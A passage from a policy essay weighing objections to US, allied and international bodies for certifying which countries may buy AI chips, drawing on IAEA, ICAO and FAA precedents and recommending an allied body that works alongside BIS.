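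**Secret evidence cannot be published.** The IAEA faced this problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors learned of hidden nuclear sites in Iraq. It began to accept intelligence from governments but kept the ability to check it. Trager and colleagues describe how the agency limited access to a few staff, punished leaks and let governments brief the director general privately. They expect similar measures to help with AI, but not to persuade governments to share everything. BIS would not have to share its evidence, so nobody outside would check it. Allies share intelligence more readily than rivals do, and some members of a worldwide body might use inspections to learn each other's technical secrets.

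**Poor states cannot afford compliance.** *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. A test that applied only to countries with large clusters would exempt most poor ones. For the rest, Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could inspect companies on behalf of any government that asked, although that government would still have to punish violations. Aviation also has a precedent for outside help. After an ICAO audit found safety problems in the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff. Such help needs funding, and O'Keefe warns that arms-control bodies have persistently been short of money.

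**Excluded states will buy Chinese chips.** Gomes argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, buyers turn to smugglers, offshore providers and unmonitored systems. Interim licences are meant to provide that alternative, and they would keep most honest buyers in listed countries from switching, especially while China produces so few chips. But a government that dislikes inspections may still prefer a supplier that doesn't require them. Only a body that included China could apply the same test to Chinese chips. Belfield thinks China is unlikely to join one, because of Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fears of espionage.

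| Objection | US list | Allied body | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier will not bind itself | Weak, unless Congress sets limits | Better, since other chipmaking states have leverage | Weak, since Washington could ignore it |
| Public tests invite evasion | Fastest to revise | Fairly fast | Slow |
| Secret evidence | Easy to use, but nobody checks it | Some sharing and some checking | Least sharing |
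| Cost to poor states | Depends on American aid | Depends on members' aid | Best placed to pool inspectors |
| Chinese chips | Strongest incentive to switch | Strong incentive to switch | Weakest, if China joins |

An allied body that shares the work with BIS looks like the best place to start. The FAA's arrangement suggests that the allied body should write the test and score countries, while BIS goes on issuing licences. BIS could depart from a score, but it would have to publish its reasons. Trager and colleagues warn that a small club would lack legitimacy in other countries. To address this, a compute body could reserve board seats for large buyers such as Malaysia and Brazil, as the IAEA does for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

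The allies would first have to agree on what to measure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the twenty regulate much the same subjects but diverge on nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold to decide which models their rules cover. The allies should find it easier to agree on how to count chips and admit inspectors, because a chip's presence in a building can be physically checked. The body could begin with those criteria and add oversight of training runs once its members had agreed on common definitions.
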